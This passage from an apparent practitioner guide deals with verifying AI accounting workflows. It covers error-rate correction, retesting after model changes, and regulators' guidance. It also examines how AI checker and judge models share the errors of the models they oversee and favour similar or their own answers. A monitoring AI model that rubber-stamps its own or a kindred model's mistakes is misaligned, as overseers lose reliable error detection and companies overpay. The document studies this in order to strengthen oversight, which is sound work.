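COSO and KPMG recommend tests with prepared cases, although neither describes this exact procedure. COSO suggests using test populations to measure an AI system's accuracy and completeness, and also suggests testing with hypothetical data and simulated attacks. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) recommends comparing outputs with baselines known to be correct.

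#### Correcting the observed rate

The company can use these results to correct the error rate that the checker reports. Suppose the checker flags 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen live invoices, or 5%. Some of the flags are false alarms, and some wrong invoices have no flag. Let *f* be the share flagged, *s* the share of errors caught, *c* the share of correct work that passes, and *p* the true error rate. Then:

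*f* = *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)

The first term is the wrong work that the checker flags, and the second is the correct work that it flags. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*f* + *c* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

= (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 4.4%

So about 44 of the 1,000 invoices are wrong. The checker caught 31 of them, missed 13, and flagged 19 correct invoices. The corrected rate is close to the observed 5% only because the false alarms and missed errors nearly cancel out. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

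The estimate is imprecise, mainly because the false-alarm rate is uncertain. Ten false alarms in 500 invoices are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1.1% to 3.6%, and over that range the estimated error rate falls from 5.7% to 2.1%. Uncertainty about how many errors the checker catches moves the estimate only between about 4.1% and 4.9%. When errors are rare, the company should therefore put more effort into verifying correct invoices than into planting more errors. If the formula gives a negative error rate, the share of live invoices the checker flagged was below its measured false-alarm rate, so the test invoices may not resemble the live ones.

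#### Why planted errors may be easier to find

A person who plants an error in an invoice usually changes one field, which then conflicts with the others. A model that misreads a quantity may carry the mistake through to the total, the description and the explanation, so they all agree. People also plant the kinds of error they can imagine, and they have often designed the checker with the same kinds in mind. Human reviewers who know a test is under way may pay more attention than usual.

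If the checker catches 70% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones, the true error rate in the example is about 6.3% instead of 4.4%. The checker then misses about 31 wrong invoices in every 1,000, more than twice as many as the company thinks.

Copies of real past errors are better test cases, particularly errors found through suppliers' complaints or bank statements rather than by the checker. Even these leave out errors that nobody has noticed. The company can look for some of those by having people redo a random sample of work that the checker passed. The share of planted errors caught is best treated as an upper estimate until such a sample supports it.

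### When a test expires

A test result applies to the workflow that the company tested. If someone changes the model or the documents it reads, the old result may no longer hold:

| Change | What may go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It reads some invoices better and others worse. | Past invoices on both versions, then a new live sample |
| New prompt | An instruction that fixes one case changes the handling of others. | The cases that prompted the change and a random sample of the rest |
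| New policy | The workflow or the checker still applies the old limit. | Cases on both sides of the new limit, with newly written expected answers |
| New document type | The model misreads an unfamiliar layout. | A separate sample of those documents |

COSO gives an example in which a legal team uses AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. A vendor's update to the text-recognition software later made the results worse, which the team discovered through its quarterly monitoring. The team returned to the earlier version within 24 hours, but with quarterly checks, such an error could have gone undetected for up to three months.

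A workflow can also fail when nobody has changed the software. In another of COSO's examples, an accounting team's model estimated monthly expenses from past invoices. A supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, and the model stopped recording the expense in months without an invoice. The company therefore has to watch for changes in its suppliers' behaviour as well as in its own systems.

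Comparing two model versions takes less manual work than testing each separately. Suppose both versions process the same 1,000 past invoices and give different answers on 30. A person needs to process only those 30 by hand, because where the versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If the new version is right on 18, the old one on nine and neither on three, the new version makes nine fewer errors. Its error rate on these invoices is therefore 0.9 percentage points lower, but the comparison doesn't measure either version's error rate. The past invoices may also not include the kinds of documents that now cause errors, so the company still needs to check a sample of current invoices.

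A change partway through a period divides the population. If the company switches models at the start of September and spreads a sample of 59 invoices over the quarter, only about 20 will come from the new model. If that model gets 5% of invoices wrong, there is a 36% chance that those 20 contain no errors. To reach the same standard for both models, the controller needs 59 invoices from each.

Vendors may change a model without visible notice, so a company can run a fixed set of invoices with known correct answers every week and investigate any change in the score. Fulmore (2026), in *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close*, recommends tracking error rates every period and deciding in advance what rate should lead to an agent's removal from the workflow. Setting that threshold early gives the people running the workflow less room to explain away a poor result.

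### Why one run doesn't settle the next

An unchanged model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, as GPT-5.4 did in many of Microsoft's test cases. If a model misreads a certain invoice one time in ten, a single trial has a 90% chance of missing the problem. It takes 29 trials to reduce that chance to below 5%.

Repeated trials of one invoice show how consistently the model handles that invoice. A sample of different invoices is still needed, because the model may handle this one perfectly and others badly. Processing 300 invoices once each gives a better estimate of the overall error rate than processing 30 invoices ten times each.

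When the company tests a past quarter, it should compare the source records with the entries the workflow made, because running the model again on a sampled invoice could produce a correct entry even though the one in the ledger is wrong. Variation in the model's output matters more when the company uses last quarter's result to predict the next quarter's, because a language model, unlike a policy engine, may not repeat a correct answer.

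Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC, in its framework for examiners, notes that validating a system at a single point in time may be insufficient when its outputs vary, or when updates, prompts or third parties change its behaviour.

### What current rules ask for

#### Auditors of listed companies

The PCAOB sampling standard dates from 1983, and its principles apply to AI work with little adaptation. Auditors must choose a population that suits the question, select a sample that represents it, and consider the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from that sample. The standard sets no fixed sample size. An amended version of its paragraph on nonsampling risk takes effect on December 15, 2026.

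The standard on internal control fits AI less well. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, if the related technology controls are effective. This is reasonable for a program that compares two quantities, but a language model that reviews invoices may judge the same invoice differently on different days. Other parts of the standard suit AI well. When auditors test a control before year-end, they must decide what further evidence they need for the remaining months, given any significant changes. They must also vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

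These duties fall on auditors, but a listed company benefits from holding evidence its auditor can use. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) reports that the PCAOB plans to research whether it needs to respond to auditors' and companies' growing use of technology.

#### COSO's guidance

COSO, which is not a regulator, gives more specific guidance on AI. It says companies should treat a model's outputs as claims that need validation, and test performance before deployment and periodically afterward. They should also reassess risks before any significant change, including one made by a vendor, affects operations. For a system that posts reconciliations automatically, COSO recommends that several people approve any change to the confidence level required for posting, and that the company then sample the results. COSO doesn't specify a sample size, so the company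 still has to choose the failure rate it wants to detect.

#### US banks

A 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on testing banks' models until April 17, 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) withdrew the OCC's own 2011 version.

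The new guidance describes validation before a model's first use, comparison of its outputs with real outcomes, and continued monitoring. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because these systems are new and changing quickly. Banks have to choose suitable controls for them through their general risk management. The Federal Reserve says the guidance sets no enforceable standards, though supervisors may act on unsafe practices or violations of law. It expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

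The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, with its framework for examiners. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists testing controls and keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions among the considerations. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that riskier uses may need more rigorous testing, and that risk depends more on the consequences of an action and the system's autonomy than on its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need closer testing than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

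The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, but it does indicate what an examiner may want to see. A bank that can show records of its population, sample, failures and model versions will find an examiner's questions easier to answer than one that has only a vendor's accuracy figure.

#### European supervisors

Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that, because of advances in AI, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, which cover what a bank does after a serious failure. The report relies on unnamed sources and describes supervisory pressure, not a published testing rule. A compliance test can reveal smaller failures, such as four days of unchecked payments, that might never trigger a recovery plan.

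## When the checker makes the same mistakes as the model

A checker can do well on prepared cases and still miss many of the errors that an AI workflow makes. Suppose a checker missed 10% of the wrong invoices in its vendor's test. If it does equally well on the invented company's 400 wrong invoices, it misses 40, and the remaining error rate (the share of work that is still wrong after all checks) is 0.4%. But if it tends to go wrong on the same invoices as the model and misses half of the 400, the remaining error rate is 2%. The company can't work out from the vendor's test which rate to expect, because the errors in that test didn't come from the company's model.

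A kind of error that the model makes and the checker misses for the same reason is called a shared blind spot.

### The miss rate that matters

The company needs to know how often the checker passes an invoice that this model got wrong, which the checker's overall accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose a second model works out every invoice for itself, and software flags any invoice on which the two models disagree. The second model is also wrong on 400 of the 10,000 invoices, so it is 96% accurate whether or not its errors overlap with the first model's. If the errors are unrelated, the second model will be wrong on only 4% of the first model's 400 errors, or 16 invoices. If half of its errors fall on the same invoices as the first model's, both models are wrong on 200.

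Two models that are both wrong may still give different answers, in which case the software flags the invoice. The chance that a wrong invoice passes is therefore:

P(second model wrong | first model wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong)

If these rates are 50% and 60%, the check passes 30% of the 400 wrong invoices, or 120. Other checkers only accept or reject the model's answer. They produce no answer of their own to compare with it, so the company has to count directly how many wrong answers they accept.

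### Four routes to a shared mistake

Mistakes can come to be shared through training, the source document, the reading of the policy, or the model's own summary:

- Models that learned from similar text can have the same habits. A European supplier dates an invoice 03/07/2026, meaning July 3. Two models that learned mostly from American documents may both read March 7 and put the purchase in the wrong quarter.
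- The source document may be wrong. In the short delivery, two models can read the supplier's invoice perfectly and both approve $4,800, because the invoice bills for cartons that never arrived.
- Both may read the policy in the same wrong way. The finance director must approve invoices above $10,000, and an invoice for $9,600 plus $768 tax comes to $10,368. If the company means the total but both models look at the amount before tax, the director never sees the invoice.
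- The checker may rely on the model's summary. The model writes "buyer confirmed the new price by email", although the buyer had only asked about it. A checker that reads this note instead of the email has no way to notice.

A checker that has nothing in common with the model can still fail if it is given a bad document or summary. For instance, the policy engine worked correctly, but it was given $1,400 as the amount of a $14,000 invoice.

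### Ordinary code can share a mistake too

Replacing the second model with a fixed program removes the habits that come from training, but the program can still repeat a mistake in its specification. Suppose a label supplier charges $10 a roll, or $9 a roll on orders of 500 or more. The company's payment manual lists only the $10 price. One employee uses the manual to write the model's instructions, and another uses it to write the checking program. When an invoice for 500 rolls arrives at $5,000, the model approves it, and the program multiplies 500 by $10 and gets the same total, so the company overpays by $500.

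More programmers would not help if they all worked from the same manual. Someone has to compare the manual with the supplier's contract.

### Why separately built programs fail together

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, an idea from the late 1970s, several teams separately write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Its advocates hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, so most of the programs would rarely be wrong at the same time.

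Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope can fail even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and separate teams tend to stumble on the same ones. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. A program chosen at random fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs chosen separately both fail on *x* with probability θ(x)², so they fail together with probability E[θ²]. If failures were independent, that probability would be (E[θ])². The difference is the variance of θ:

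E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = Var(θ)

Unless every input is equally hard, programs fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent, because the variance in difficulty across inputs is positive.

Suppose 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard:

| Cases | Share of cases | Chance that one program fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
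| Hard | 10% | 41% | 16.81% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 1.69% |

Each program fails on 5% of cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of cases (5% × 5%), but they fail together on about 1.7%, nearly seven times as often. When one program fails, the case is probably a hard one, so the other has a 34% chance of failing too, instead of 5%.

Voting also helps less than it would if the programs failed independently. With three such programs, a majority fails on 3.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% under independence. Adding programs to the vote keeps improving the result in this example because fewer than half of them fail even on hard cases. If 60% of programs failed on the hard cases, a vote of three would get those cases wrong 65% of the time, more often than a single program would.

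Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of how difficulty varies in real software, so they used assumed values. In one example, a system needed 17 programs to be as reliable as five programs would be if they failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee's result describes the average over programs chosen at random, and they point out that a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs. A company that can test several checkers may therefore find one whose errors rarely overlap with its model's. It has to test for this and can't assume it just because different people built the checker and the model.

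### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence came a year later, in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The researchers had 27 students at two American universities write the same program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a more thoroughly tested program.

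The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 that would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in theory but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults they describe to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry rather than to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Programs from the two universities also shared failures, so a common teacher can't explain them.

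#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the student programmers had worked casually, that the programs were too small and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own study of six programs, in which they had found few identical faults.

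In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and had never tested whether the programs failed independently. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which also found that failures were not independent. One of the critics took part in that experiment, and its development method was close to the critics' own.

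The reply is convincing on independence, although it gives only one side of the argument. The critics' objection about scale was reasonable. Students wrote the programs, which ran to at most about 1,000 lines and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson had already cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications.

Extra versions still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, while a system of three failed on about 0.004%, roughly 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundred times. The practical lesson is to claim only the improvement that someone has measured. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

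The question is relevant again because language models have made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions of a program from one specification. Versions written by one model have more in common than those written by 27 students.

### How often language models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. They used two public sets of multiple-choice answers and asked, for each pair of models, how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

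| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies did, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a drawback of pairing the two best models on the market.

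Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. The marking model overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. In an accounts department, a checker like this would pass some incorrect entries and flag some correct ones.

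The 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of the first model's errors that a second model misses. It corresponds to the second factor in the formula above, and the first factor can be large or small. A multiple-choice question also offers only a few wrong answers, whereas an invoice amount can be wrong in thousands of ways. Two models that misread an invoice independently would seldom arrive at the same wrong amount, but two that copy the same wrong figure from it always will.

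Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied models that judge other models' answers. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured the similarity between each judge and each model by how much more their answers to a multiple-choice version of the questions overlapped than their accuracy alone would produce.

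Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, the Llama model got 51% correct and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

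The judges' marks combine correct and incorrect answers, so the study doesn't give the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. The judges also had only their own knowledge to rely on. A checker given the warehouse's count has a different and easier task. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and neither tested invoices or legal filings.

### Self-preference and checking across families

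Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own work more highly than it deserves. To measure its effect on checking, researchers have to separate it from the checker's general leniency and from the difficulty of spotting that model's errors. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them.

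On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. After adjusting for lenient checkers and for errors that were easy to accept, the researchers found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. If the same ratios applied, a checker that misses 10% of other models' errors would miss between 20% and 49% of its own, or 82 to 195 of the 400 wrong invoices. False acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones, so the 71% is probably too high for ordinary documents.

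Hiding the model's first answer from it did little good. When it had to solve the same problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. Repeated rounds of checking didn't help much either. After five rounds in which a model revised its answers using its own verdicts, only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers had become right, depending on the dataset.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared three arrangements: a model checking itself, a model checking others in its family (such as a larger and a smaller Qwen), and a model checking another family's work. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured what they call verifier gain:

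gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

At the invented company, 96% of invoices are right before any check. If a checker passes every correct invoice and misses 40 wrong ones, 99.6% of the accepted invoices are right, a gain of 3.6 percentage points. If it misses 200, the gain is 2 percentage points.

The gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own answers and generally largest when the checker came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Some newer models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they had already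 checked their work while solving the problems. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers.

In their November 2025 study, Lu and colleagues tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters on puzzles, mathematics and general knowledge. No published test appears to compare checking within and across model families on accounting entries, or to include the leading models of late 2026.

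Two studies from 2026 show how much sharing remains when a company adds more judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* calculates how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). At that correlation, no panel, however large, could be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges (1 ÷ 0.391). All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

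*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open judge models provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. More variety among the judges reduced their shared errors, but changing the model family, prompt style or random starting point of training did not eliminate them. Two Qwen judges that differed only in that starting point had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

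### Is a second AI model worth having?

Companies are already being advised to check one AI model with another. KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025) reports a panel discussion in which Alphabet's corporate controller listed five controls for AI in finance. One was to have "a second, independent AI model" corroborate the first one's results. The other four were human review, tests with known answers, data analytics and an outside assessment, so she wasn't proposing that a company rely on the second model alone. But the second model needs to be independent of the first, and buying it from another developer doesn't establish that it is.

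A company can change who makes the checker, what evidence it sees, or how it works. Each change deals with different shared mistakes:

| Source of the shared mistake | Model from another developer | Separate evidence | Fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Reduces it | Helps if the new evidence is easier to read | Removes it |
| Wrong source document | No effect | Removes it | No effect |
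| Reading of the policy | May reduce it | No effect | Removes it only if someone else interprets the policy correctly |
| Model's summary | No effect | Removes it if the checker gets the originals | No effect |

#### A different developer

The evidence favours using a model from another family as the checker, rather than a second copy of the same model. Using one costs little, and the benefit is real but limited. By the formula for panels, two judges with a correlation of 0.24 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges, and two with a correlation of 0.375 are equivalent to about 1.45.

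A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and the study attributes the gap to these shared errors. Part of the gap may also arise because weaker models can outvote the strongest one.

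At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. This suggests using a second model to raise doubts rather than settle them. If two models disagree about an invoice, at least one is wrong, and a person has a reason to open the file. If they agree, that is weaker evidence of a correct answer than the company may think. This is at least consistent with *Flycatcher* and *Booker*, where false citations remained in the filings after litigants used several AI tools.

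#### Separate evidence

The argument for giving the checker separate evidence is based more on logic than on experiments. If 350 cartons arrived but every model has only an invoice for 400, better models will more reliably agree on the incorrect invoiced total of $4,800, while a single weak model with the warehouse's count can find the error. The company should pay to get the checker a delivery record, the original email or the bank's own statement before it pays for a third or fourth model.

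The new evidence helps only if the checker uses it, and a checker may approve work while largely ignoring the document it was given. Jin and colleagues replaced each medical image with a similar but different one. After the swap, 66.4% of the models' mistaken approvals and 70.4% of their correct ones stayed the same. Some approvals could rightly stay the same, since similar images can have the same answer. A company can run a stricter version of this test by attaching a delivery note with a different quantity and seeing whether the checker still approves the invoice.

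#### A different method

Checking helps most when it is a different and easier task than doing the work. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where a checker can test a finished answer against the rules. The gains were smallest on questions of knowledge, where checking an answer requires the same facts as producing it. On an invoice, checking that quantity has been multiplied correctly by price is similar to checking a Sudoku. Classifying a printed carton as packaging or marketing is closer to a question of knowledge, and a second model may well repeat the first one's choice.

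A fixed program is the best method for tasks it can do, such as adding up an invoice's lines.

A company that needs to use a model as the checker can ask it a narrower question. Jin and colleagues had a model produce a rival to the original answer and identify the smallest visible difference between them. A fresh copy of the same model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. A company checking an invoice might ask what number appears beside "cartons received" on the delivery note, rather than whether the invoice is right.

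In an early trial, this method caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. The benefit outweighs the harm when half of the answers are wrong. But if the invented company's checker had passed 200 wrong invoices and 9,600 correct ones, the method would, at the same rates, catch 48 errors and hold up about 1,160 correct invoices. The company would do better to use such questions only on the kinds of invoice where it knows the checker and the model make the same mistakes.

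### Measuring dependence

To find out how far its checker shares the model's errors, the company needs real errors, rather than planted ones, that someone found without using the model or the checker. It can get them from suppliers' complaints and bank statements, or by having people redo a random sample of the work. Errors that the checker flagged are useless on their own, because they include none that it missed.

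If the checker produces its own answers, the company can run it on past invoices with known correct answers and count the results:

| | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 930 | 30 |
| Model wrong | 20 | 20 |

In an invented sample of 1,000 invoices, the model is wrong on 40 and the checker on 50. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on two invoices (1,000 × 4% × 5%), but both are wrong on 20. The checker is wrong on about 3% of the invoices the model got right and on half of those the model got wrong.

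Goel and colleagues describe a standard measure for such tables, called error consistency. It compares *o*, the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong, with *e*, the share that independence would predict:

(*o* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

= (0.95 − 0.914) ÷ (1 − 0.914) ≈ 0.42

A result of 0 means the errors overlap as often as chance would predict, and 1 means the two systems are always right or wrong together. Two accurate systems agree most of the time, however much their errors overlap, because both are usually right. The raw figures, 95% agreement where chance predicts 91.4%, therefore make the problem of shared errors look trivial.

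Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so the company should also record how many of the 20 pairs of wrong answers match. If 12 do, the checker would pass 12 of the model's 40 errors, or 30%. With only 40 errors, the true rate could be from about 17% to 47%.

#### Using live work

Collecting errors this way is slow. At a 4% error rate, people have to redo 1,500 invoices to find about 60 errors. The company can get a similar estimate with less work by using the flags that its staff already resolve. Suppose the checker flags 300 of the month's 10,000 invoices, and staff establish from source records that 200 of those are wrong. They then redo a random 500 of the 9,700 that passed and find ten errors, or 2%, which implies about 194 errors among all the passed invoices. The checker has therefore missed about 49% of the month's errors:

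194 ÷ (194 + 200) ≈ 49%

The estimate is still quite uncertain, with a plausible range of about 32% to 64%. Even 32% is more than three times the 10% in the vendor's test.

As in a compliance test, the people who redo the invoices should work from source records before they see the model's answer.

#### Finding the cause

A checker may miss many of a model's errors because the two share a blind spot or because the checker is poor in general. To tell the difference, the company can copy the design that Jin and colleagues used and give the checker errors that another model or a clerk made, without revealing their origin. If a checker that misses half of the model's errors also misses half of these, replacing it with a better one makes sense. If it misses only 10% of them, it is particularly weak at catching this model's errors, and a checker with different evidence or a different method is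 more likely to help.

The two sets need to contain similar kinds of error. If a clerk's errors are easily spotted typing mistakes and the model's involve tax or credit notes, the comparison would measure difficulty instead of dependence. Errors that another model made on the same invoices are a better match.

The company should also count misses by type of error, because an overall miss rate can hide a type that the checker never catches. If the checker catches all 30 arithmetic errors in the set and misses all 30 errors in tax treatment, its overall miss rate is 50%. With separate counts, the company can keep the arithmetic check as it is and send invoices with unusual tax treatment to a person.

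#### After a change

Fixing shared errors can make the model and the checker more alike. A developer who finds one will tend to add it to the test cases for both and adjust both until they pass. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each program more reliable but may reduce the differences between them. If the company keeps some real errors out of both sets of test cases, it can use them to check whether the model and the checker now share more errors.

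A better model can also make the checker less useful. Suppose the checker catches 200 of the 400 wrong invoices, and a new version of the model gets exactly those 200 right. The model's error rate falls from 4% to 2%, but the same 200 errors still reach the ledger, and the unchanged checker now misses all of the model's errors.

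## Combining the checks and deciding what to release

No set of checks finds every error, so before a company releases payments it needs to estimate how many errors remain and of what kind. The invented company's 400 wrong invoices a month fall into five kinds. Record matching and policy rules catch most of the errors in four of these kinds. Neither can show whether the model interpreted a contract correctly, so a second model checks the 1,500 invoices whose amounts depend on a contract term.

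| Kind of error | Before any check | Main check | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread amount | 120 | Order and warehouse count | 6 |
| Duplicate | 60 | One-to-one matching and running totals | 6 |
| Wrong payee | 40 | Bank details on file | 4 |
| Breach of the approval limit | 60 | Policy engine | 3 |
| Misread contract term | 120 | Second model | 60 |
| Total | 400 | | 79 |

The error rate falls from 4% to 0.79%. Of the 79 errors left, 60 (76%) are misread contract terms, which only another reader could catch. Perfect matching and rules would remove only the other 19.

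Multiplying the miss rates makes the checks look much better than they are, because it assumes that every error faces both. Records and rules miss 19 of 280 errors (6.8%) and the second model misses half, so by this calculation only 3.4% of the 400 errors, about 14, would get past both. But an invoice can match its order and delivery even though the model overlooked a rebate in the contract.

Now suppose a person also reads the contract behind each of the 1,500 invoices and misses 12 (10%) of the 120 misread terms. With the other 19 errors, 31 remain. If the second model's misses were unrelated to the person's, it would catch half of the 12 misread terms the person missed, leaving 25 errors. But a badly drafted clause can mislead both, so the company should plan for 31 until it has measured how often they miss the same errors.

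The second model's miss rate also needs measuring, because published results for AI reviewers vary widely. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, but combining the systems' findings would combine their false alarms too. In software, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that models reviewing a finished program barely beat chance.

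A small random sample would not reveal the 79 errors reliably. The chance that 59 invoices contain none of them is:

(1 − 0.0079)⁵⁹ ≈ 63%

With 31 errors left, the chance of a clean sample is 83%. A clean sample is the most likely result in both cases, so the controller can't tell from it whether the extra reading achieved anything.

### Which checks must run before the payment

Because a wrong payment is hard to recover, every check that could stop one has to finish before the bank receives the instruction. For the invented company, a sensible order is:

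1. Software compares the invoice with the order, the warehouse's count and earlier invoices.
2. The policy engine applies the approval limits to the amount that software has just confirmed.
3. A person reads the contract if the amount depends on it.
4. The workflow posts the entry, and a postcondition confirms what changed in the ledger.
5. Just before payment, software compares the instruction with the approved amount and the bank details on file, and runs the approval rules again.
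6. After payment, the controller reconciles the bank statement and looks for deliveries without an invoice.

Automated checks come early so that people don't spend time on invoices that software would reject. The amount check has to come before the approval rules, which could otherwise let through a $14,000 invoice recorded as $1,400.

After any correction, the invoice goes through all the checks again. Suppose the person reading the contract finds a delivery charge that raises an invoice from $9,600 to $10,400. The invoice now needs the finance director's approval, although it passed the approval rules at the lower amount.

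Some rules apply throughout a period, so checking the position at the end isn't enough. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long business tasks, requires its process check to fail an agent that lets a cash reserve fall below its minimum, even if later transactions restore the balance. If a bank requires a company to keep $200,000 in an account, software has to check the balance before each payment, because a customer's deposit may have hidden a breach by the end of the month.

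### Setting the threshold for a hold

Holding every invoice would prevent most wrong payments, but suppliers would wait and staff would fall behind. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats both acting wrongly and stopping unnecessarily as failures. When an agent stops before a critical step, it passes if it lacked permission to continue and fails if it had permission.

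Let *p* be the chance that an invoice is wrong after the checks so far, *L* the loss if the company pays it anyway, *D* the cost of holding and reading it, and *s* the chance that the reader finds the error. Releasing the invoice costs *pL* on average. Holding it costs *D* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, because the reader may miss the error. Holding is cheaper when:

*p* > *D* ÷ (*sL*)

The cost of reading depends on how thorough the reader is. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time to find one. If κ is five minutes, a reader needs about 11.5 minutes to find 90% of errors, and one who stops after four minutes misses 45%. At $72 an hour, 11.5 minutes costs about $14. Adding $1 for an ordinary delay brings *D* to $15.

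| Possible error | Cost of holding | Loss if the company pays | Hold if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread contract term | $15 | $600 | 2.8% |
| Wrong bank account, money lost | $15 | $4,800 | 0.35% |
| Misread contract term, 2% discount on $4,800 about to expire | $110 | $600 | 20% |

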